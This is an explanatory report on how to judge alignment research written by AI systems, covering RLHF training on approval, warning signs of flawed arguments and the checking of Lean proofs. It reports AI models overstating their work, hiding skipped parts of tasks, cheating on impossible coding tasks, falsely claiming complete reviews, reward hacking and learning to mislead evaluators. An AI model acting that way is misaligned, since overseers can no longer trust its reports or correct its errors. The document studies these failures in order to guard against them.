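# Judging the quality of conceptual alignment research produced by AI systems

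## What conceptual alignment research is and why its quality is hard to judge

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers intend, and that keep doing so once they are more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of this research is experimental. Researchers train models and study their behaviour or internal workings. The rest, conceptual alignment research, consists of arguments, definitions, theorems and plans, often about systems that nobody has built yet, and much of it can't be tested by experiment. AI systems now produce conceptual research too, and people have to decide which of it to believe.

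Work by human researchers shows what conceptual alignment research can look like. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published an argument about how trained goals generalise. Training keeps a model because it scores well, but a model can score well while pursuing a goal that only coincides with the intended one on the training data. The two goals may therefore diverge in new situations. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proved theorems about an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to prove them. Roughly, no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against those probabilities while risking only a limited loss. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a research agenda called eliciting latent knowledge, which asks how to get a model to report the information it has when nobody can check its answer.

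Conceptual alignment research is work on making AI safe that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle alone, so people have to judge it by weighing arguments. For example, a mathematician can check Garrabrant's proofs about an idealised reasoner line by line, but no proof settles whether that reasoner resembles any system a company will actually train, which is what a safety researcher most wants to know. Conceptual research is sound if its conclusions follow from its premises and those premises hold in the case its author has in mind. This report does not discuss deliberate sabotage by the AI, because the quality of the research is hard to judge even without it.

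### Three kinds of domain

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research fields by how people evaluate work in them.

In some fields, researchers judge a new idea mainly by whether it improves a clear metric. Carlsmith calls these "number go up" domains. His standard example is a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Parts of alignment research work like this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to improve scores on public benchmarks for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They chose benchmarks because, they write, it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI in general.

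Carlsmith calls physics, biology and most other sciences "normal science". Reviewers in these fields ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well conceived or an interpretation fits the data, but experts mostly come to agree on the answers. Carlsmith attributes this to steady contact with experimental results and to formal methods like those used in mathematics. Sciences with less of these tend to struggle. Neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, economists can seldom run controlled experiments, and physicists find it hard to settle disputes over theories that make no testable predictions. Experimental alignment research does rather well by this standard because researchers can run experiments on a model at computer speed and look inside it.

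Conceptual research is research that has neither support. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people think, argue and come to a view but never find out whether they were right, or at least not in time. He thinks humans have a much weaker record in this kind of work than in the sciences, citing how much disagreement persists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the most influential figures in alignment research, disagreed for about a decade over how hard the problem is and how to approach it. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, observed that both men were honest and that onlookers still could not work out which of them to believe. Researchers who are more optimistic about alignment report much the same difficulty. Jan Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when he led alignment work at OpenAI, acknowledged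 that researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual piece is real progress.

Carlsmith argues that philosophers agree fairly well about which papers are first-rate, even when they disagree about the answers, and that automating research at the level of the best humans only requires recognising work at that level. But two first-rate papers can defend contradictory conclusions, and a developer choosing a training method needs to know which is true. Carlsmith himself considers even this much disagreement a reason for pessimism.

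The boundary also moves as ideas become testable. Ideas about models that feign good behaviour began as pure argument, and researchers can now test some of them on real systems. Carlsmith is concerned with whether a test is available when somebody has to act on the work.

### Can one separate conceptual work from ordinary science?

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science is already full of conceptual work, and gave an example from biology. Published figures for how long a nerve cell takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters differ by a factor of ten, with some sources giving about 1 millisecond and others about 10. A scientist who trusts only experiments might repeat both measurements, find that both replicate, and conclude that biology is messy. According to the reader, the 1-millisecond experiment measures how fast the neurotransmitter clears from the gap between cells.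 It assumes, without saying so, that the neurotransmitter clears by being reabsorbed, but most of it drifts away. To notice this, someone has to ask whether the experiment measures what it is supposed to measure. The reader argued that if ordinary science depends on such questions, an AI trained only on experimental feedback may turn out to be bad at ordinary science too.

Carlsmith answered that he had defined conceptual research by the tools available for evaluating it, rather than by the kind of thinking that produces it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls under normal science because physicists could check it by calculation and observation. The same holds for the neurotransmitter claim, because once somebody has proposed it, a biologist can probably design an experiment to test it. He agreed that science needs conceptual thinking and found this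 somewhat reassuring, since companies that want to automate biology will have to make AI good at such thinking.

This seems right as a definition, but it doesn't address the reader's further point. If an AI reports that a paper is missing a key idea and names the idea, a person can usually check, but a report that nothing is missing gives them nothing to check. Carlsmith replied that people have the same problem when they ask an AI for a better model architecture, because they can test its suggestions but can never be sure it suggested everything. That is true, but an engineer who misses a better architecture only loses some efficiency. An argument that a system is safe is largely an argument that nobody has overlooked a way for it to go wrong, so one omission can be enough to make its conclusion wrong.

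*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a spectrum from crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and reliably agree, to fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Fuzziness alone does little harm. People are very good at recognising a photograph of a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Problems arise with what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success and which people judge in a "systematically flawed" way, not just an erratic one.

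Systematic errors are harder to correct than random ones, because averaging the judgments of more reviewers reduces random error but doesn't remove a blind spot they all share. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled. The whole profession accepted it, and abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905.

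This category only partly overlaps with Carlsmith's, because empirical projects can also contain hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. An AI agent may run a flawless experiment on whether a small model lies, but somebody must still decide what the result implies about a much larger model in a situation too dangerous to test. The difficulty therefore affects more research than just the papers that look like philosophy.

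Physicists gave up the mistaken theory of the aether because they kept testing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on correcting their mistakes in a similar way. If researchers wrongly judge that a powerful system is safe, a company may deploy it, and the harm may come before anybody finds the mistake.

### Judging the work and judging its source

People who say that AI-written research is hard to evaluate usually have in mind what Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, which means judging a piece of work by examining the work itself. Process-focused evaluation means judging it by what is known about the person or system that produced it. For example, a physicist can evaluate a string theory textbook by working through the equations, while most other people look at who wrote it, where the authors teach and who reviewed it.

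In practice, almost every judgement combines evaluating the output with evaluating whoever produced it. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob does not seem able to invent such a story. If Bob were much cleverer, the same alibi would be weaker evidence. Carlsmith's example of a purely output-focused judgement is checking a factorisation. Anyone can do this by multiplying the two numbers, whoever supplied them, but little in alignment research can be checked this way.

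The mixture explains why peer review among humans is a poor guide to how well people will review AI research. A researcher reading a colleague's argument knows a good deal about the colleague, usually including that she is trying to get the answer right and not merely to please the referee. That knowledge makes up for much of what the researcher can't judge from the argument alone. It is harder to get such knowledge about an AI system, so reviewers have to rely more on reading the argument, which was already the weak part of reviewing conceptual research.

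AI assistants can help people read the research, an approach known as scalable oversight, and researchers can test whether a system that works carefully on checkable problems also does so on others. Josh Clymer takes the second approach in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025). He proposes that people grade how an AI agent responds to evidence and whether it spots the important uncertainties, using questions on which the graders hold no strong opinions. They would then rely on those habits where nobody can grade the conclusions. He accepts that this could fail, for instance if the agent has instead learned to make its reasoning appear reasonable.

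### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for automating alignment research rests heavily on Leike's claim that "evaluation is easier than generation." If the claim holds, humans can leave most of the production to machines and spend their own time on review. He argued for it with examples. Computer scientists believe that a large class of problems has solutions that are quick to verify but slow to find. Spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning, and buyers can compare phones they could not build.

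Leike's most relevant example is academic peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews at three hours each take 12. Yet when the organisers gave the same papers to two separate committees, the committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. Leike found this impressive for roughly an eightieth of the effort. It is less impressive given that two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, as physicists once were about the aether. The figure does show that reviewers have some ability to predict what other reviewers will like.

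Leike listed exceptions to his claim, such as signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate. He also said that his examples do not prove the principle for alignment research. He left open how much easier evaluation remains when the evaluator gets no feedback from the real world, as when a programmer must review code without running it. This is the main question for judging conceptual research.

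He also made a good argument that if people cannot recognise good alignment research, human research is in trouble too, because anyone who solved the problem would be unable to convince the rest. Carlsmith's distinction partly answers this. The humans-only route only requires that people can evaluate research written by humans, and they can use what they know about the authors to do so.

Other critics make a similar point by counting. Suppose that, among all documents of some fixed length, 2^200 would strike a reviewer as promising alignment proposals, and 2^100 of those are also correct. A system that picks at random among the promising ones finds a correct one with probability 2^-100. The numbers are invented, and the argument as stated would apply equally to human authors, who do write sound papers. They manage it because they look for the truth rather than drawing at random from everything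 persuasive. Selecting more strictly for what looks promising will therefore not solve the problem. Either the author's process has to favour the truth, or the reviewer has to find a test that separates true proposals from merely persuasive ones.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, doubts that someone reviewing an AI's alignment research will know which test to use. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth compares this person to the client in a comic sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. A client who understands so little cannot pick a competent expert, frame the question, or tell when the answer is wrong. The last failing is the worst, because the client cannot correct a failure without seeing it. A reviewer of the essay replied that validation is easier than generation,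 and that it would be a peculiar world if true ideas had no advantage over false ones in open debate. Both can be right, because people gain a greater advantage from checking instead of generating when they already know more about the subject. Wentworth therefore advises people who hope to delegate the alignment problem to study it themselves.

In January 2025 Wentworth turned this into a forecast. An AI company builds a system that can do useful research and has it work on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The system produces what he calls slop, work that "looks fine at first glance", in a field where errors are hard to see. The company believes it has solved the problem, builds the stronger system, and discovers its mistake too late. Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) quotes the passage approvingly and argues for research into making AI more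 coherent, so that it would accept the conclusions its reasons support and recognize the limits of its knowledge.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied under Demski's essay that "AI that produces slop" is nearly another name for AI that does not work very well. He doubted that a system whose safety ideas merely sound good would have better ideas for improving itself. He thinks the underlying problem is that superintelligence is easier to build than to align, partly because builders can use trial and error. AI assistants too weak to solve alignment will therefore fail to solve it in time, and it hardly matters whether they write something plausible but wrong or admit that they do not know.

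Demski's answer to the question about self-improvement was that developers can quickly test whether a change makes a system perform better today, and discard bad ideas, but they cannot quickly test what the change will lead to several generations later. A system trained on the quick feedback may therefore be good at finding immediate improvements but unreliable at judging their long-term effects, so "weak" is a poor description of it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that capable models' outputs on very hard tasks are quite often extremely misleading.

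Whether an admitted failure is better than a hidden one depends on how people would respond to an honest "I don't know". Byrnes assumes that somebody will build superintelligence regardless, and on that assumption he is right that both lead to the same outcome. Demski concedes this for any company that would ignore its own system's doubts. But the difference matters a great deal for a company or government that is prepared to wait. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the two failures because leaders who know their research programme has found no solution can still hold back.

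### Why this matters for plans that hold AI near human level

Some plans for the coming years depend on this willingness to wait. Developers would stop at systems about as capable as human experts, then use the time and many copies of those systems to find out how to align anything stronger. In 2023, OpenAI announced a version that did not include stopping. It gave a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever four years to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at a human level, and then have it solve the rest of the problem. Leike discussed this plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

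The plan is attractive because a thousand fast copies of a competent researcher could get through decades of work in a short halt. But suppose they write a thousand papers, of which three hundred are sound, and nobody can tell which. The developers cannot build on the sound papers as they could if they knew which ones to trust, and if they build on all thousand, they build mostly on errors. The plan is only as useful as the research that can be trusted, which may be much less than the total.

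Holding AI near human level helps with evaluation because, as Carlsmith points out, work at the level of top human experts is much easier to review than work far beyond it. He also expects that much of the work needed to get trustworthy AI researchers is experimental, and that these researchers could then help improve the methods for judging the rest. But Yudkowsky's and Christiano's arguments were also at human level, and their readers could not settle them in ten years. Institutions may do no better than individual readers. Nate Soares thinks that without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively difficult to build a bureaucracy that reliably tells real solutions from fake ones (*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, 2023).

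Someone must also eventually decide whether the halt has achieved its purpose. The case for going ahead would draw on many experiments, but inferring from them that a more capable system will be safe is itself conceptual research. Under such a plan, AI systems would probably write much of that research.

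## How AI-written research can look right and be wrong

People also write plausible but wrong arguments. AI-written arguments need separate attention because developers train language models partly on human approval, and this training affects which mistakes remain in the finished work.

### Training on approval

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the reward model. This process rewards correct answers only to the extent that people rate them more highly.

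Training a model on reviewers' ratings works well on easy questions, where reviewers see errors and mark them down, but on hard questions they miss some errors, and training doesn't remove those. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80 and miss 20. If training removes 70 of the errors they would catch and none of the others, 30 remain. The model is much better, but reviewers now miss two-thirds of its errors, up from a fifth. Training can also add errors. If an invented statistic raises ratings, the model will invent more statistics.

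Human researchers also want approval from referees and employers, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training optimises AI-written research for approval more strongly, and that its errors therefore concentrate where human reviewers are least likely to look.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this with two small models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a couple of simple tests themselves. The researchers, who knew which outputs were correct, then had people judge outputs from before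 and after RLHF without telling them which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
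| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The question-answering model already made up evidence before training, but afterward the evidence was more convincing and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

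Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs may explain much of that paper's result. In the question task, the training code kept only about the first tenth of each passage and gave the reward model none of it. The model therefore usually lacked the text it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model had no passage to check the answer against. When the critics fixed this in one of the three set-ups, correctness rose along with the reward, but they did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen replied that developers often truncate texts and that real raters often have no time to check a long source.

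The experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, where graders can usually look something up. It may be better evidence about conceptual research, because someone grading an argument about a system nobody has built, much like that reward model, has no passage to compare it with. But the models were small and the tasks had known answers, so the percentages should not be applied to conceptual research.

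Later work supports the general mechanism. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made two of Meta's small Llama models more indifferent to truth. Sharma and colleagues found that raters in one of Anthropic's datasets tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users so much that it was unreliable. A researcher who asks such a model about her own theory may get more support than the theory deserves.

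Explanations can persuade people to accept answers they cannot check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates hard exam problems with AI answers, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and, by the paper's figures, about 53% of the wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these rates to 75% and 58%. Showing arguments both for and against it lowered acceptance of wrong answers to about 47%. Each group had only 25 people, so a difference of five points is about five judgements. Still, asking for the case against a conclusion takes little effort, and people who saw both sides accepted wrong answers least often.

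### Unfamiliar mistakes, arguments nobody can follow, and volume

Bowkis and colleagues name other causes that would remain even if approval and correctness coincided in training.

Experienced reviewers know which mistakes their colleagues tend to make, but an AI system may make different ones. Suppose an AI agent designs a test of whether a model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden aim. The agent might save the test in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model can read the name and realize it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a referee who read in the paper that the model behaved well would have little reason to ask about file names. Models can also sometimes tell who wrote a text from small cues in the wording, so a test written by an AI might be recognizable by its style. Such mistakes can be easy to fix once somebody thinks of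 them.

Other arguments may be beyond human understanding. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a solution for superintelligence could depend on concepts humans don't have, or on rules of thumb that an AI picked up from patterns in enormous amounts of data. For example, an AI might define a new property of a network's internal states and argue, based on a regularity across millions of training runs, that no system with this property will deceive its operators. A reader could check that the AI uses the term consistently and still have no idea whether the regularity would hold for a new kind of system. Evaluators in Wen's experiment faced a small-scale version of this problem. When they couldn't follow the code, they relied on running a few tests, which the wrong programs passed.

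A high volume of papers makes these problems worse. If careful reviewers miss one serious error in every fifty papers, a field that produces fifty papers a year ends up with one such error a year, while a group of AI agents that produces fifty a day ends up with one every day. Reviewers with a long queue also tend to read faster and catch fewer errors. Some errors will also spread. One way errors become correlated is that an agent invents a flawed measure of honesty and other agents spend months improving scores on it, so all their results share the flaw.

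### How models present their own work

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described using Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on difficult projects. He thinks they had learned a general tendency to make their work look successful. He doubts that they planned to deceive him and mainly blames training on poorly graded tasks.

The models oversold what they had done. They often reported long lists of completed work, sometimes with check marks, and little about what was missing. In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so a user could interrupt it at various points. Opus wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, Opus called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.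 When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, it said no.

The parts a model left out were typically the hard ones, where it was more likely to fail. Greenblatt guesses that training had rewarded models for skipping parts where a failure would be obvious and for not mentioning the omission. When a task had complicated constraints, the models very often relaxed them, and did not always say so. A solution to the easier problem was typically of no use to Greenblatt.

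Some reports disclosed the gap in a limitations section, but in words that hid how serious it was. A reader could not tell that the model had skipped part of the task or had taken an approach it knew would not work. The write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers too.

On conceptual and writing tasks, by contrast, Greenblatt noticed that the models barely seemed to try. He suspects that they put less effort into work that doesn't resemble tasks a program could have graded in training. This observation bears most directly on conceptual alignment research, but he gives much less detail about it than about the coding projects.

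All this is one user's experience, informed by conversations with others. He was working near the limit of what the models could do and often left them unsupervised for long periods. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less. He also says he often couldn't tell whether a model was misaligned or just not good enough at the task. The difference matters to readers, who may find signs that a model skipped the hard part but no sign that it tried its best and made a mistake.

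Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. These estimates were for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer.

That year ends in April 2027, and so far the overselling appears to have continued. Bowkis and colleagues cite the makers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, including a collection of mathematical proofs awaiting approval. They counted a file as covered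 if the model had seen even one line unique to that file. The agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 had the best coverage, with 47 complete reviews out of 100, but it wrongly claimed full coverage in 39 of the other 53. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

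In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found these models clearer than earlier ones, but clear writing can be wrong. Anthropic has also acknowledged that reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task, becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

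None of these studies repeated Greenblatt's tasks, so they can't show whether the problem has shrunk since April. They also mostly concern work that leaves a record, where you can prove from a log that an agent never opened a file. It is much harder to prove that an agent never seriously looked for a counterexample to its own argument.

### Warning signs

Some of these faults are visible in the text. Human authors make them too, so finding one only justifies a closer look, and a paper with none of them may still contain an honest mistake. Greenblatt warns that any particular check works less well once a system is optimising to pass it, so these signs will also become less useful if developers train models against them.

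One sign of a flawed argument is a key term that changes its meaning. Suppose a paper on making models honest defines an honest model in its introduction as one that reports what it believes. In the experiment, "honest" means that human raters accept the model's answers, because that is what the author could measure. The conclusion then returns to the first meaning. Each sentence is reasonable by itself, and training on human approval favours arguments that read smoothly. Wen's models, for example, learned to avoid open contradictions and commit subtler fallacies. To check for a change in meaning, a reader can substitute the definition for the term wherever it appears.

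The paper may also pass over a hard step in a phrase such as "it follows easily" or "standard methods extend this". Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found this in mathematics when they asked a small model for every pair of functions that satisfies a certain equation. After two failed guesses, the model produced the correct pair without deriving it, checked only the case n = 1, and declared it the only solution. Its training had rewarded correct final answers regardless of the reasoning. The researchers think such models often remember the answer from earlier training. Conceptual research seldom has a known answer to remember, but it often has a welcome one, such as that the proposed method is safe, and a model can jump to that just as easily. Similarly, Kulkarni (2026) writes in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm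 II* that systems that design algorithms often drift towards "plausible but unjustified heuristics" without a separate agent for proofs. It helps to decide which step should be hardest before reading how a paper handles it.

Sometimes a paper's conclusion is stronger than its evidence supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents did, and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted when users challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent said its change ensured that a database's tables would exist, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. An alignment paper might similarly test three small models and draw a conclusion about all models.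 Graders who can't check the work may reward confident claims of success, so a reader should work out what the evidence supports before reading the conclusion.

The last sign is a limitation that voids the result. A paper might present a method for detecting deceptive models and mention near the end that it needs labelled examples of the model deceiving people. But the method is meant for models whose deception has gone unnoticed, and nobody would have such examples for those models. Greenblatt's models often documented a problem when they should have fixed it, perhaps because graders had accepted such disclosures without checking how the problem affected the result. Reviewers would do well to read the limitations first and check whether the main claim survives each one.

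## Checking a proof

Proofs are the part of conceptual alignment research that people can check most reliably, because each step either follows from what came before or doesn't. Anyone who wants to rely on an AI-written proof needs to ask four questions, in this order:

1. Does each step follow from the earlier ones? A computer can answer this if somebody writes the proof in a formal language.
2. Does the formal theorem mean the same as the prose that describes it? A computer can confirm that two formal statements are identical, but a person has to compare a formal statement with an English sentence.
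3. Are the definitions the intended ones, and does the proof take anything for granted that it shouldn't? A computer can list the definitions and the axioms (statements accepted without proof), but people have to judge them.
4. Do the theorem's assumptions hold in the case the reader cares about? No proof checker examines this.

Alignment researchers have to go beyond the third question because they want to apply their theorems to machines and the people who run them. Pure mathematicians can usually stop there, since a theorem about prime numbers only has to apply to prime numbers.

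### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

Lean is a language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Most Lean proofs build on a shared library called Mathlib. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one full time, at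 a page a minute, would take about two years.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a day, as their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same export file, a bare record of the proof's steps. Volunteers then wrote a short file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. The volunteers also ran the export through several proof checkers written in different programming languages. The export can't run any code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could have interfered with these checks.

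They used several checkers because a checker is also a program and can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help, passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of a second checker. Lean's developers quickly fixed the bug. Two of the checkers that examined the Riemann proof now come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, so the remaining risk is mainly in the compilers and other software they depend on. Breitner, who created one of these two checkers, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

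People could trust a proof this long because they only had to read a short statement, which is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal version of the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and in number theory had also vetted it. If Alpöge had needed to write his own definition of the zeta function, somebody would have had to check that too, because a mistake in it might have made the theorem easy to prove.

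These checks establish that the theorem is true but, as Torres points out, they don't explain the proof. A much shorter version of the proof would give mathematicians a better chance of working out why the theorem is true.

Readers of a proof in ordinary prose have to check the whole argument as well as the statement, because an error on any page could invalidate the proof. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

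### When the formal theorem is not the intended one

In his post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to interpret the claim that a computer has checked a theorem. He includes a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it without an error.

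This slip does little harm, because nobody could go on to prove the statement. Slips that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Google DeepMind's public collection *Formal Conjectures* contains Lean versions of many famous problems. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a proof-finding system on 236 of its entries. The system proved eight conjectures that the collection listed as open, and exposed several faulty statements by disproving them in a few lines. One was the Poincaré conjecture, which is known to be true, but the Lean version left out a hypothesis. A very short proof or disproof of a famous claim is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

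AI judges catch many of these errors, but not all. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes an audit of 225 Lean statements that researchers had flagged as suspect. Two models each judged whether the statements were faithful to the original problems. They agreed that 187 were unfaithful and 17 faithful. The researchers then pointed out that each of those 17 problems should have a single answer, yet Lean had accepted two. Both models reversed all 17 verdicts. They may have recognised a real error once they had the evidence, or just gone along with a leading question. In either case, the attempt to prove a second answer exposed the problem.

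Long definitions make the comparison harder. Buzzard describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable for a theorem that mathematicians already believe, because a wrong definition would probably have made it false. The same reasoning doesn't work for a new theorem about AI, because nobody knows beforehand whether it should be provable, and it may be provable only because a definition is wrong.

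The proof may also cover less than the paper does. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. As Buzzard reports on Xena, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but its headline theorem in Lean is a corollary from section 5. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main result.

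The code can also contain hidden assumptions. An author who can't formalise an earlier result may add it as an axiom. Rute (2025), writing in a forum for Lean users, wouldn't forbid this but thinks that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warns about contradictory conditions placed before a theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem whose conditions can't all hold at once is valid but worthless. A reader can guard against this by asking for an example that satisfies every condition, which Lean can check.

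### A correct theorem beside a wrong argument

Even when the Lean theorem matches the written one, a valid Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the school-level problem of proving that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, which proved the theorem but gave no evidence that the user's argument was right.

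Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code for a major result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the matching estimate in Lean needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The Lean code establishes the final theorem, but a researcher who borrows the stronger estimate from the paper relies on a result that no computer has checked.

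Alignment researchers would do a lot of this kind of borrowing. They usually want a theorem about one idealised agent because its reasoning might extend to a system they are building. To judge whether it does, they have to understand why the theorem holds, so they need the written argument and have to check it separately.

### False proofs and the Erdős problems

A flawed proof can look just like a correct one if nobody has put it into Lean. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) tried GPT-5 on five fairly simple conjectures in combinatorial optimisation, the study of finding the best choice among finitely many. They gave it one or two related papers for each problem but didn't tell it the conjectures. GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for the three easier problems, and for one of these it found a valid result that refuted their conjecture. It failed on a problem that required combining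 two papers. On the hardest problem, it proposed the algorithm they had in mind but analysed it incorrectly. An expert could easily accept an answer like this, because recognising the right algorithm gives them less reason to suspect the analysis.

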